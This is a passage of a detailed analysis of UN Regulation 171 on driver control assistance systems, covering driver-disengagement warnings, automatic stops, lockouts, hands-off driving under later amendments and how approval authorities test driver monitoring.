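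Depending on the system's safety concept, the manufacturer may start the warning sequence at any stage, skip stages or combine warnings. The car may also hold back one warning while another is active, so the driver might not get a hands-on request during an eyes-on request. By skipping stages, a cautious manufacturer can make the car respond much sooner than the tables suggest. For example, if a car went straight to a direct control alert after 5 seconds and the authority treated this as the first escalated alert, the car would have to begin stopping by 15 seconds.

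Warning drivers sooner means more warnings for those who were about to look back at the road anyway, and people who get many unnecessary warnings may stop taking them seriously. The regulation sets only the latest permitted times and lets the manufacturer decide how much sooner to warn.

### The automatic stop

When the warnings fail, the car must activate what Regulation 79 calls the Risk Mitigation Function. GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)* summarises an early definition from the UN's task force on driver assistance. Under that definition, the RMF is an emergency function that steers the car for a limited time when the driver becomes unresponsive, to stop it safely within a "target stop area".

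With medical emergencies in mind, the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed that the car warn and "possibly revive" the driver while changing lanes towards a place with a low risk of collision, such as the hard shoulder. Their proposal mentions health problems, and GlobalAutoRegs has since marked it as superseded.

The function was added to Regulation 79 partly to keep existing products on sale. In February 2021, OICA's expert told GRVA, the UN group that drafts these rules, that manufacturers could no longer get approval under the 03 series for safety systems that authorities had previously approved. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Germany's expert explained that authorities had approved these systems as corrective steering, "which was not really intended like this".

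Germany could accept the function without lane changes, but wondered whether to allow lane changes for every kind of vehicle on every type of road, and asked about pedestrian safety. The United Kingdom saw benefits but thought it was unclear how robust the communication with the driver would be. When Norway's expert asked about risks, OICA's expert answered that zero risk didn't exist, but that the organization knew of no crash or critical situation that these systems had caused. Because cars seldom use the function, the absence of known crashes is weak evidence that it is safe.

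WP.29's parties adopted the 04 series that June by 7 votes to none, with 27 abstentions. The abstentions probably came from the EU's 27 member states, whose votes the European Commission casts together. Three years later, a function that few parties had voted for became compulsory in every system approved under Regulation 171.

Regulation 171 also gives the function a second purpose. The car can't necessarily distinguish a driver who has fainted from one who is absorbed in a film, and it must respond to both in the same way. The stop rescues a driver who has fainted. A driver watching a film can still override the system at any time, and the braking may well get their attention after the sounds didn't. For this driver, the stop is mainly a final warning and a reason to respond sooner next time.

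The 18-second limit covers only the time until the car begins to stop. From 130 km/h, steady braking at 2 m/s² takes another 18 seconds and 326 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² halves both figures. A driver who looked away and never looked back would travel about 810 to 980 metres in all. Gentler braking gives the traffic behind more time to react, but it also keeps the car moving for longer without a responsive driver.

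Outsiders can find it hard to tell when the stop begins, because the first step may be a change inside the software. In January 2026 France proposed that testers check the driver warnings and hazard lights against an objectively determined starting point. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA offered an alternative and GRVA postponed the discussion. In May France made a broader proposal, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers show testers how to identify the start of any system intervention. Manufacturers that use an on-screen message for this would also have to document the delay before it appears. A car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres during a half-second delay.

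Regulation 171 requires a "safe stop", but the car does not have to leave the road or reach the hard shoulder. If the system offers lane changes that the car proposes or starts itself, the Risk Mitigation Function must be able to change lanes on a highway. The regulation defines a highway as a road with physically separated directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system must be designed to move towards a slower lane or an emergency lane when possible and safe. Presumably the drafters limited this duty to these cars because they already need sensors that cover the sides and rear.

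Other cars may stop where they are, even in the overtaking lane of a motorway. A car that can change lanes may also do this if it finds no safe gap, or if it is on an ordinary road, where cars aren't required to be able to change lanes. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. A bend or a lorry may hide the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, and hazard lights help only drivers who can see them.

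Stopping in a live lane is also an accepted fallback for more capable systems. An automated driving standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2024), covers "straight-stop and in-lane stop" among its minimal risk manoeuvres, the fallback actions a system takes to reduce risk. The argument for stopping in the lane is that the realistic alternatives are often worse, because the car either continues with nobody supervising or stops steering, as a Regulation 79 car may do after 60 seconds.

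Normally the system must not start a manoeuvre if it has detected that the driver is disengaged, because the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes. The lane-change duty departs from this rule, since the car may have to change lanes during an emergency stop without a driver supervising it. This makes sense if one lane change towards the hard shoulder is less dangerous than standing still in fast traffic.

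### Locking out drivers who keep ignoring warnings

The car must have a strategy for disabling the system when a driver shows "prolonged insufficient engagement". The strategy must apply at least when a driver's inattention has led to more than one unavailability response. The system then stays unavailable for the rest of the "start/run cycle", which normally ends when the driver switches the car off.

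The minimum requirements are lenient in two ways. They don't impose a penalty after the first automatic stop, even though the driver has by then ignored every warning. After the second stop, a driver who has pulled over can apparently end the lockout by switching the car off and on again. The regulation doesn't require the car to keep any information about the driver from one journey to the next.

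Drivers who respond dangerously late, but early enough to avoid a stop, may never meet the minimum condition for a lockout. A driver could look at a phone for 12 seconds, look up just before the direct control alert, and do the same a minute later. At 130 km/h, they would travel 430 metres each time without watching the road. The provision on repeated glances might not help, since it refers to "short" ones. A manufacturer could count these episodes as prolonged insufficient engagement and lock the driver out, but the words "at least" make this optional.

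A stricter lockout also has a drawback, because drivers who are tired or determined to use their phones still have to drive home, now without help staying in their lane. However, driving without assistance gives people an immediate reason to look up, and drivers who expect a lockout may change their behaviour before one is needed.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group, made a proposal on repeated or prolonged disengagement before the regulation was in force. GlobalAutoRegs lists the document with the date 30 July 2024.

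### Ability and its visible signs

Legally, a driver is disengaged when unable to perceive, plan or decide safely "and to intervene". The car measures the driver's behaviour, which is only a loose guide to that ability.

| Part of the definition | Sign that the car measures | What the sign can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Direction of the eyes or head | Whether the driver has noticed what is there |
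| Planning and deciding | None directly, though a drowsiness check may help | Whether the driver is thinking about the traffic |
| Intervening | Hands on the wheel | Whether the driver is ready to brake, or to steer in the right direction |

The mismatch produces errors in both directions. Someone glancing at a phone can usually look up and drive, and an attentive driver with their hands in their lap can grip the wheel in a moment, but the car must treat both as disengaged if they carry on for long enough. Read literally, the "and" in the definition might even exclude a phone user who is holding the wheel, because that driver can still intervene. The warning rules avoid this problem because either sign alone triggers a warning.

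The hazard might already have arrived by the time the car could establish that a driver was unable to respond, so it is safer to act on the visible signs that tend to come first.

The opposite error, missing a driver whose mind is elsewhere, is harder to deal with. The drafters conceded only that monitoring can't assess cognitive disengagement "directly", which leaves room for indirect evidence. A driver whose gaze stops moving between the road and the mirrors, or who makes no small steering corrections for a long time, may be disengaged. But an attentive driver on an empty motorway can show the same pattern, particularly when the car is steering.

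Undetected inattention also affects what the car is allowed to do, because under several rules the absence of a warning counts as a sign that the driver is engaged. The system may take bends at a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s² only if, among other conditions, it isn't giving a disengagement warning. An absent-minded driver who triggers no warning can therefore be taken through bends at accelerations meant only for attentive drivers. Manufacturers may also list driver monitoring among the strategies that keep the system controllable, meaning that the driver can still prevent harm when something goes wrong. In the original version of the regulation, lane changes are less affected by undetected inattention, since the driver must command or confirm each one and so has to follow the traffic at least a little.

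A driver's response to a warning is better evidence of their ability to supervise the car than the signs that triggered the warning. To respond to a request to hold the wheel, the driver has to notice it, understand it and move. Somebody who fails to do this several times in 10 seconds probably can't or won't supervise the car. Responding correctly is weaker evidence, because a driver can learn to put a hand back on the wheel while still thinking about something else. Drivers whose hands and eyes are in the right place get no warnings, so their responses are never tested.

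A manufacturer could test every driver's attention by asking for a response at intervals, whatever the sensors show. Many trains do this with a vigilance device, which requires the driver to press a button or pedal. In a car, such requests would interrupt attentive drivers too, and people might soon learn to answer them by habit.

Neither the original text nor the changes proposed since then require this. A 2026 proposal to supplement the original version, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify how cars assess visual engagement. It would also state in the introduction that the regulation is based on current technology and will be continuously reviewed as data come in. The proposal for the 02 series includes "enhanced driver disengagement monitoring", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

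## Hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

Two later versions of Regulation 171, the 01 and 02 series of amendments, allow hands-off driving on some roads. They also let the car start manoeuvres without the driver commanding or confirming them.

| | Original version | 01 series | 02 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off driving | No | On highways, up to 130 km/h | Also on "highway-like" roads |
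| Manoeuvres the car starts itself | No | On highways, with the driver's hands on the wheel | Also on other roads, and during hands-off driving |
| In force from | 22 September 2024 | 26 September 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

The detailed 01 series requirements described below come from UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024). WP.29 made some changes to this text before adopting it in March 2025.

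### Driving with hands off the wheel

The 01 series allows the car to withhold hands-on requests on a highway at up to 130 km/h, but it does not give drivers permission to let go of the wheel. The car must show clearly whether it is withholding the requests, and the display must not actively encourage drivers to take their hands off the wheel. A picture of a steering wheel with no hands on it is acceptable, although many drivers will probably think it means they can let go.

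Under the original version, a driver who watches the road with their hands in their lap gets a warning within 10 seconds, and the car starts to stop by 30 seconds. Under the 01 series, the same driver can continue like this for a whole motorway journey.

In return, the car must react sooner when a hands-off driver looks away. The first eyes-on request is due after 5 seconds at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and after 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Between 60 and 130 km/h, the limit in seconds is

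t = 5 − 1.5 × (V − 60) / 70

where V is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h this gives 4.1 seconds, during which the car travels 115 metres.

The later steps are timed from the first request, so they move forward too. The table shows the latest times for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back. The times for hands-on driving are the same in the original version and the 01 series.

| Step | Hands on the wheel | Hands off, at 130 km/h |
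|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| More intense request | 8 s | 6.5 s |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | 11.5 s |
| Start of the automatic stop | 18 s | 16.5 s |

The gain is 1.5 seconds, or 54 metres at 130 km/h. There is no gain in a motorway traffic jam, where the speed stays below 60 km/h.

A second new duty is to detect a blank stare, which an ordinary gaze check misses. While the car is withholding hands-on requests, it must issue an eyes-on request if the driver's gaze hasn't moved for "a significant period of time". The manufacturer decides how long that is and explains the choice to the approval authority. This is the closest the 01 series comes to checking whether the driver's mind is wandering, and it applies only to hands-off driving.

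### Getting the driver's hands back

A hands-off car will sometimes need its driver to steer, for example where a highway ends. If the car detects such a limit in advance, it must issue a hands-on request at least 5 seconds before reaching it, which is 180 metres at 130 km/h. If it detects the limit later than that, it must issue a direct control alert, unless it will keep helping with the steering once the driver has taken hold, in which case a hands-on request is enough.

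For these late discoveries, the manufacturer must show the authority that the situation stays controllable. It must assume that the driver needs at least 1 second to respond to the alert and take hold of the wheel, unless it can show that specific strategies keep the car controllable.

A car can drift most of the way to a lane marking in 1 second. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it starts drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it reaches the marking in 1.6 seconds. A driver who takes hold after 1 second has 0.6 seconds left to correct the drift, and a driver who takes 2 seconds is already crossing the marking. The 1-second figure is a minimum, and the manufacturer must allow more time where the situation calls for it. But the driver may also have been looking at a phone for 3 seconds without any warning, and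 would then have to work out what is wrong before steering.

The 01 series is meant to make such moments rarer through stricter requirements for the car. A system that withholds hands-on requests, or starts its own manoeuvres, must avoid a collision when another car cuts in, when the car in front brakes, or when the car in front swerves away and reveals something ahead. It must also aim to respond to roadworks, closed lanes and toll stations, if only by alerting the driver. While the driver's hands are off the wheel, sideways acceleration in bends may not exceed 3 m/s².

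### When the car decides to change lanes

Under the original version, the car can suggest overtaking a lorry, but it stays in its lane until the driver agrees. Under the 01 series, it can announce the lane change and carry it out unless the driver objects. Inattention that the monitoring fails to detect therefore matters more under the 01 series, because the car can change lanes even if the driver misses the announcement.

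UNECE's text sets conditions for manoeuvres the car starts itself. The car must have a justifiable reason for the manoeuvre, such as following the route. It must announce a lane change visually and by another means, such as a sound, unless it has assessed that the driver saw the message. It normally indicates for at least 3 seconds before crossing the lane marking. The driver must have enough time and an easily accessible way to reject the manoeuvre. If the driver rejects it, the car may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

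The car must also have evidence that the driver is paying attention. It may not start a manoeuvre within 7 seconds of issuing an eyes-on request, and it must have detected the driver looking in a direction appropriate to the manoeuvre shortly beforehand. For a lane change, that presumably means a mirror or side window. The second condition is more useful because a driver who looks at a phone for 4 seconds at a time may never get an eyes-on request. The manufacturer decides how recent the look must be and in which direction, subject to the authority's assessment.

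The rules for judging gaps show why the driver's look in the mirror matters. The system must be designed so that a vehicle approaching in the target lane needn't brake harder than 3 m/s², and so that the gap never shrinks below the distance the car itself travels in 1 second. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h and another approaches at 130 km/h. If the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line, as the rules allow the system to assume when it has already tracked that vehicle for a second, the gap at that moment must be at least 43 metres:

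- 3 metres lost before the braking starts (8.3 m/s × 0.4 s)
- 12 metres lost during the braking (8.3² ÷ 6)
- 28 metres for the final 1-second gap

If the rear sensors detect no vehicle, the system must assume that one is just out of range, but it need not assume that the vehicle is travelling faster than 130 km/h. On an unrestricted stretch of German autobahn, a car approaching at 200 km/h would need about 170 metres by the same calculation. A driver who checks the mirror might see it before the sensors detect it.

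The 01 series does not allow the car to start manoeuvres itself while it is withholding hands-on requests, so the driver must be holding the wheel when it does. A driver whose hands are off the wheel can still command or confirm a lane change, because the system need not treat free hands as disengagement while those requests are withheld.

A car that starts its own manoeuvres must also ask the driver, while the car is stationary, to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system. It must ask at least once a month, or at least once every three months for each user if it can tell its users apart. Many drivers will probably confirm without reading the information, as with most such requests.

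### A stricter lockout

Every car approved under the 01 series, including one without any hands-off function, has to lock out inattentive drivers sooner. The original version requires a lockout only after a second automatic stop. The 01 series requires one after any of the following:

- one automatic stop
- two direct control alerts caused by prolonged inattention
- three escalated requests within 30 minutes

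Repeated ordinary requests must also lead to a lockout, but the manufacturer sets the number of requests and the period. The lockout lasts at least 30 minutes, counted while the car is switched on, so a quick restart shouldn't shorten it.

This change closes much of the gap left by the original version. If a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for 12 seconds at a time, each look now counts towards the limit, and the third within half an hour disables the system. The change does not depend on hands-off driving and would have made sense in the original version.

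### The 02 series

The 02 series, which WP.29 adopted in June 2026, removes both main restrictions on manoeuvres that the car starts itself. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, these manoeuvres may take place "in non-highway environments" and while the car is withholding hands-on requests. The regulation's list of manoeuvres includes turning at junctions, going round roundabouts and steering around obstacles, so a car in town could start these manoeuvres itself. On a motorway, it could change lanes while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

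The 02 series also tightens the monitoring of disengagement and adds requirements on controllability in complex situations. Some of its provisions were also relevant to older versions, so the task force on driver assistance extracted them for a supplement to the 01 series. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed supplement from May 2026, the car would have to assess changes in the direction of the driver's gaze, apparently in hands-on driving too. The supplement would also relax some requirements. The 01 text forbids a manoeuvre if the car has detected that the driver is disengaged, but the supplement would forbid it only after more than 2 seconds of disengagement, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres. It also seems to let drivers look at the dashboard for up to 3 seconds. Both changes would reduce nuisance interruptions, since drivers need to check their speed.

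In December 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed that manufacturers report manoeuvres the car starts while the driver is disengaged, according to GlobalAutoRegs' document list. A June 2026 amendment listed on GlobalAutoRegs added the words "while the driver is detected to be disengaged" to an item in the table of reportable data. If manufacturers collect this data properly, it would show how often the system starts manoeuvres without the driver supervising.

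The new UN rules for fully automated vehicles take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The 02 series will probably follow a similar timetable, because WP.29 adopted it at the same session and it faces the same six-month objection period. Until then, a manufacturer that wants its cars to start manoeuvres themselves on non-highway roads needs an exemption, like the one Tesla used in the Netherlands.

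The original version remains available alongside the newer series. GRVA was still adopting supplements to it in May 2026, which would be pointless if nobody could use it. A manufacturer whose car changes lanes only on command therefore has little reason to accept the stricter lockout of the 01 series.

### Highway-like roads

Many fast dual carriageways separate opposing traffic but don't count as highways, because pedestrians and cyclists may use them. For these, the task force introduced the "highway-like road". Under the definition on GlobalAutoRegs, such a road has:

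- at least two lanes
- a speed limit of at least 80 km/h
- a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions
- no pedestrian crossings, railway crossings or road junctions on the level

The supplement to the 01 series would allow hands-off driving on these roads at up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer would have to demonstrate that the system operates safely around cyclists. The car would have to verify the road's characteristics for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds, and ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least 7 seconds before the highway-like section ends. At 130 km/h, a car covers 500 metres in about 14 seconds, less than half the 30-second alternative.

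Cyclists are the main new hazard. A car doing 130 km/h gains almost 31 metres per second on a cyclist doing 20 km/h, so it closes 107 metres in the 3.5 seconds for which a hands-off driver may look away before a warning is due. OICA proposed a test with a bicycle target moving along the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The test would check whether the car reacts to a cyclist, but the driver is supposed to respond when the car doesn't.

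GRVA's experts disagreed about the idea at their May 2026 session. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Chinese expert said it was incompatible with China's road classification, and the French expert said it was meant only for the 02 series. The Norwegian expert asked what the safety benefits might be, and the report records no answer. GRVA then adopted an amended supplement and sent it to WP.29 for a vote in November 2026. If WP.29 approves it, the supplement would enter into force around mid-2027.

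The 01 and 02 series would overlap. A paragraph added to the 02 series in June lets countries start refusing certain older approvals on 1 September 2029. In OICA's draft on GlobalAutoRegs, these were approvals under the preceding series for cars that can drive hands-off on highway-like roads. Manufacturers could start with the 01 series but would have to meet the 02 series to be sure of keeping access to every market.

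### The case for and against hands-off driving

Japan and the industry associations CLEPA and OICA submitted proposals for withholding hands-on requests in May 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' document list. The regulation's introduction lists comfort and a lower driver workload as the general reasons for this kind of assistance. There is also a reasonable safety argument for replacing hand checks with eye checks. Hands-on requests interrupt drivers who are already watching the road, and relaxing the weaker hand checks while tightening the stronger eye checks could leave drivers more attentive overall.

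But the hand check also works as a backup for the camera. If a driver wearing opaque sunglasses lowers only their eyes to a phone, the camera may detect nothing. A hands-on car still requires them to keep a hand on the wheel, while a hands-off car lets them hold the phone in both hands. The 01 text lets the manufacturer define when the car may withhold hands-on requests, within the limits on road and speed. The paragraph on withholding doesn't expressly require the requests to resume when the camera loses sight of the driver's eyes, though a careful authority could insist on this.

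Drivers with their hands off the wheel also need time to reach it, and experiments are needed to show how much that delay matters in a real emergency. In the same month as the proposals, the Japanese institute NTSEL gave the task force a study of unexpected malfunctions during hands-off use. The most general objection is that drivers may rely too much on the system, because a car that steers itself for an hour while their hands are in their lap feels much like an automated one.

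Road safety groups also took part in the debate. In September 2025, the European Transport Safety Council submitted a paper entitled *Can we give DCAS more authority without compromising safety?* GlobalAutoRegs lists it alongside the council's paper on crash data recorders for these cars. The two subjects are related because, without recorded data, it is hard to tell after a crash whether the system was steering and whether the driver was watching.

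The objections seem stronger against the 02 series than against hands-off driving on motorways alone. Under the 01 series, a driver who has let go of the wheel still decides on every lane change. The 02 series removes this remaining task, and driver monitoring has to make up for the loss.

### The dispute over evidence

In January 2026, China asked GRVA whether there was evidence that the earlier series were safe enough, because it was watching Regulation 171 closely while developing its own national standard. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, its representative also asked whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys, or set up feedback loops on safety, before adopting the amendments.

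GlobalAutoRegs' list of documents for 2025 includes a European Commission questionnaire, with replies from Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom, the industry associations and road safety groups. The Joint Research Centre tested Level 2 cars and studied how effective driver monitoring is, how drivers react and how controllable the cars are. In January 2025 the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked for experience from systems already in use or development.

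None of this could show how cars approved under the 01 series behave in traffic, because the proposal for the 02 series is dated 7 November 2025, only six weeks after the 01 series took effect on 26 September. The text of the 01 series had itself appeared only 12 weeks after the original version took effect. Experience from the United States, where General Motors has sold hands-off cars since 2017, could have provided some of the missing evidence.

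The task force chair replied that each new series adds use cases and doesn't repair deficiencies. This explains why the amendments are so frequent but doesn't answer the question about evidence. Each series relies on the previous one's monitoring to keep drivers attentive, so any weakness in that monitoring would carry over into the new uses, where the driver has less to do. GRVA's chair set a higher standard by recalling that the regulation was expected to improve safety.

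Norway's warning that driver assistance was coming too close to automated driving also bears on manufacturers' incentive to seek approval for automated cars. To get that approval, a manufacturer has to show that the car can drive safely without supervision. If it gets almost the same functions approved as driver assistance, it can rely on the driver to catch mistakes, and the driver stays responsible. Manufacturers therefore gain less from meeting the harder standard as the 02 series allows more.

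GRVA considered a single text, so it adopted the better monitoring, which Norway welcomed, together with the new freedoms. The two can in principle be separated, as the supplements for the older versions show. In March 2026 the task force agreed to pause before its next phase of work, according to its minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. In its May report, it asked GRVA for feedback on how the existing provisions had worked in practice.

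## How approval authorities test driver monitoring

Regulation 171 sets out in detail how to test whether a car brakes for a pedestrian. The dummy must cross at 4.6 to 5 km/h, on a path that would meet the car's front within 20 centimetres of its middle. The regulation has no comparable test for driver monitoring. An approval authority must check that the monitoring works, but it agrees the test scenarios with the manufacturer case by case. The original version does not specify how many drivers to test or the minimum share of inattentive moments that the car must detect.

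The authority relies on an audit of the manufacturer's engineering, physical tests, and data the manufacturer collects after sale. According to the introduction to UNECE's text, this combination compensates for uncertainty about situations that nobody tests directly.

### The manufacturer's evidence

A manufacturer applying for approval must supply a documentation package in two parts. The formal part describes what the system does, which sensors it uses and how it stays safe in normal operation and when a component fails. The authority must make sure this part remains available for at least 10 years after production ends. The second part, a detailed hazard analysis, is confidential and stays with the manufacturer, so assessors may have to visit its offices to read it.

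A checklist in Annex 3 lists what the manufacturer must provide. For driver monitoring, the main items are:

- an outline of the monitoring system and its warning strategy
- the areas of view that count as relevant to driving
- the strategy for drivers who give no input for a long time
- the strategy for locking out drivers who repeatedly disengage
- "evidence of effectiveness" for the monitoring and the warnings

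Assessors could interpret the last item quite differently. A warning is effective only if the driver responds to it, so a demanding assessor could ask for a study showing that the warnings got distracted ordinary drivers to look up. Another might accept figures on how often the camera detected the company's own test drivers looking at their laps. The regulation doesn't define effectiveness, specify how much evidence is enough or require anyone to publish that evidence.

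Annex 3 sets a general standard that the system must be free from "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This would be tough to meet for monitoring, because the manufacturer would have to show that the car and its supervising driver are together at least as safe as a driver alone. But the annex gives no method for making the comparison, and a new system has no crash record before it goes on sale.

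### When a car falls short

The wording of a requirement determines what happens if a car doesn't meet it. A car that breaks a "shall" requirement during the assessment doesn't comply. If the car doesn't meet a "shall aim to" or "shall be designed to" requirement, the manufacturer can still get approval by showing the authority why this happened and how the system remains free from unreasonable risk.

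The time limits for warnings are "shall" requirements. If a test driver looks at their lap and the eyes-on request comes after 6 seconds instead of 5, the car fails. The wording is softer for the purpose of the warnings, which is to keep the driver engaged. The system "shall be designed to" ensure this. The difference is reasonable because a manufacturer controls when the car beeps but not whether the driver pays attention. A car can therefore meet every deadline even if many of its drivers are inattentive.

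The deadlines may not apply if the camera misses a glance altogether. The paragraph on gaze suggests that a missed glance breaks the 5-second limit. However, the regulation's general definition counts a driver as disengaged only when the system has determined it, and on that reading the 5-second period never starts. The authority would then have to rely on a separate requirement that the car have means to "appropriately" detect disengagement. Neither reading sets a minimum detection rate.

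### The audit of the safety concept

Assessors check the manufacturer's analysis of what could go wrong. The analysis must cover malfunctions, cyberattacks, reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver, and the risk that a system with no fault misinterprets a situation. An assessor therefore has good grounds to ask about a driver who wears opaque sunglasses or holds a phone against the top of the steering wheel. Annex 3 leaves the choice of hazards to the authority, so another assessor may not ask about these cases.

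The manufacturer's explanation has to be "understandable" and "logical", and its validation plans must be suitable and complete. The assessors also inspect the results and can order their own tests. They must simulate a failure in at least one component, for example by replacing the signal from the driver camera, but they are not allowed to test how the system reacts to several failures at once. Replacing the camera signal shows whether the car detects a failed camera, but gives little evidence of whether a working camera would mistake a driver reading a message for one watching the road.

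The audit also covers how the manufacturer manages safety. The manufacturer must show that it has effective processes from design to operation, and that it regularly carries out independent internal audits of them. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers demonstrate this again at least every three years. Its proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require the safety concept to describe what the car does if it detects that the driver has disengaged during a manoeuvre.

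One paragraph of Annex 3, paragraph 4.3, deals directly with monitoring. It requires the authority to check "a number of scenarios" to verify that the monitoring and warning system performs effectively, but it doesn't specify how many scenarios or describe them.

### Tests on the track and on the road

The authority or its technical service must carry out or witness the physical tests in Annex 4, which includes a table matching requirements with tests. For driver warnings, disengagement detection and foreseeable misuse, the table refers to the audit and to a general paragraph on creating scenarios in agreement with the authority. For the automatic stop, a footnote leaves the scenarios and procedures to the authority and the manufacturer. Each requirement needs some testing on a track or public road.

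In a plausible test, the driver looks down at their lap while an assistant times the warnings, and they then repeat this with the driver's hands off the wheel. Under Annex 4, testers should aim to do dangerous tests, including the automatic stop, on a track.

Leaving the scenarios open lets assessors test weaknesses that depend on where the camera is, such as by using a hand to block one behind the steering wheel. Manufacturers might also tune their software to a fixed list. But under these rules the manufacturer helps choose the scenarios, so unexpected tests are less likely unless the authority uses its right to add some. Results from different authorities are also hard to compare when each has run different checks.

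The tests of the car's own behaviour are much more specific:

| Scenario | Car under test | Other road user |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in on a highway | 120 km/h | 70 km/h, ending up 21 metres ahead |
| The car in front swerves to reveal a stationary one | 70 km/h | 50 km/h, swerving 3 seconds before it would hit the stationary car |
| A pedestrian crosses | Speed based on the manufacturer's declaration | 5 km/h |
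| A cyclist crosses | Speed based on the manufacturer's declaration | 15 km/h |

The 21 metres come from the regulation's time to collision of 1.5 seconds at a speed difference of 50 km/h. For most scenarios, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the car can avoid a collision without the driver's help. The authority bases its tests on that declaration, then varies the conditions, for instance by using another type of vehicle or placing the vehicle further to the side.

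The driver may not correct the steering during these tests, and driver input must not affect the result. This is the right way to measure what the car can do alone. But the driver supervises the car to make up for what it can't do, and the tests don't measure how well drivers do this.

Afterwards, the authority tests the car on public roads in at least one country where it will operate. The authority chooses the route and time of day, and must include difficult conditions such as tight bends and changing speed limits. The drive excludes safety-critical scenarios, so a tester would not, for example, stare at a phone in traffic until the car stopped. The authority must record the drive and can ask for logs of any data the system uses. It could compare video of the driver's face, second by second, with the system's assessment of the driver's attention, although the regulation doesn't require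 this.

### What a few successful runs can show

The car must pass each basic test of its own behaviour twice. If it fails one of the first two runs, the tester repeats the test once. The manufacturer must also supply evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90 per cent of such tests.

Two passes show very little about reliability on their own. If a car fails a scenario with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing twice in a row is

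(1 − p)²

A car that fails 78 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of two clean runs. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above 78 per cent. Allowing a third run makes the test easier to pass. A car that fails half the time then has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and a pass rules out only failure rates above about 86 per cent.

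A car would have to pass 29 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent while 0.9²⁸ is just over. Nine successes in ten runs is an observed rate of 90 per cent, but is compatible with a true rate as low as 61 per cent. The regulation relies on the manufacturer's documents for the missing evidence, but doesn't specify how many runs they must cover.

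The physical tests are, in effect, spot checks on the manufacturer's evidence. They would expose a car that can't do what its manufacturer says, and an authority with doubts can demand more runs. The number of runs matters more for machine-learned software, which may handle nearly identical situations differently. Amendments from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would add a paragraph on "non-repeatable outcomes" to Annex 4.

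For monitoring, the original version has no rule on repeat runs and no counterpart to the 90 per cent figure. A camera that misses one long glance in ten would still detect five staged glances in a row 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and the authority might see nothing wrong.

More runs with the same person wouldn't show that the system works for other drivers. If the car detected all 29 glances by one test driver, this would be good evidence that it works with that driver's face, seat position and glasses. But a camera that works perfectly for most people may fail almost every time for someone with narrow eyes or heavy make-up. To show that it works for at least 90 per cent of drivers, the manufacturer would need to test 29 different people, chosen to represent those who will use the car, and succeed with all of them.

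### Who plays the driver in controllability checks

The regulation treats controllability, the driver's ability to prevent harm when something goes wrong, as a probability but sets no minimum for it. The system "shall be designed to" keep its actions controllable, taking into account the driver's potential reaction time. The original version of the regulation gives no figure for that time.

The authority assesses the manufacturer's controllability strategies mainly through the audit. It must also check some critical scenarios, such as an object that is hard to detect or a system reaching its limits. Annexes 3 and 4 do not require ordinary drivers to take part. If a professional tester plays the driver, they will usually expect the event and have practised their response. Their reaction shows the best case, but the safety argument depends on how people react after an hour of uneventful driving.

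A manufacturer can choose to study ordinary drivers. Annex 5, on simulation, defines "driver-in-the-loop" testing, in which a person operates a simulated car, but simulation is optional. If 20 people without special training met an unexpected steering fault and all kept control of the car, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 86 per cent of similar drivers could do the same (0.86²⁰ is about 5 per cent). Up to 14 per cent might still fail, so if the fault were common, the manufacturer would need to run a larger study or make the system fail more gently.

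Such a study would also test the driver and the car together. In the prescribed tests of the car, the driver must not help, and in a staged monitoring test, the driver only pretends to be distracted. So an authority could approve a system without anyone having measured how a genuinely distracted driver copes with its mistakes.

### Whether later versions add a pass mark

The changes to Regulation 171 since 2024 seem to leave this approach in place. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the 01 series mentions neither a study with participants nor a minimum detection rate. The record of the January 2026 session at which GRVA discussed the 02 series mentions "enhancements" to the monitoring provisions but no new method of validation. Both are short summaries, so an annex could contain a detailed change that they omit.

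According to GlobalAutoRegs, a supplement to the 01 series proposed in April 2026 would clarify the testing requirements and add safety management processes while cars are in use. As summarised, neither change would specify how many drivers' faces a camera has to work for.

### The drowsiness rule

Other rules show that regulators can specify how to validate monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers drowsiness warnings in vehicles designed to exceed 70 km/h. The Commission reasoned that such a system infers a person's state indirectly, so neither a set of defined tests nor a machine imitating a driver could test it fully. It therefore requires manufacturers to test the system on people:

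1. At least 10 people who had no part in developing the system drive in a simulator or on a road, where a safety backup must be able to intervene.
2. About every 5 minutes, they rate their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The system must warn them by level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".
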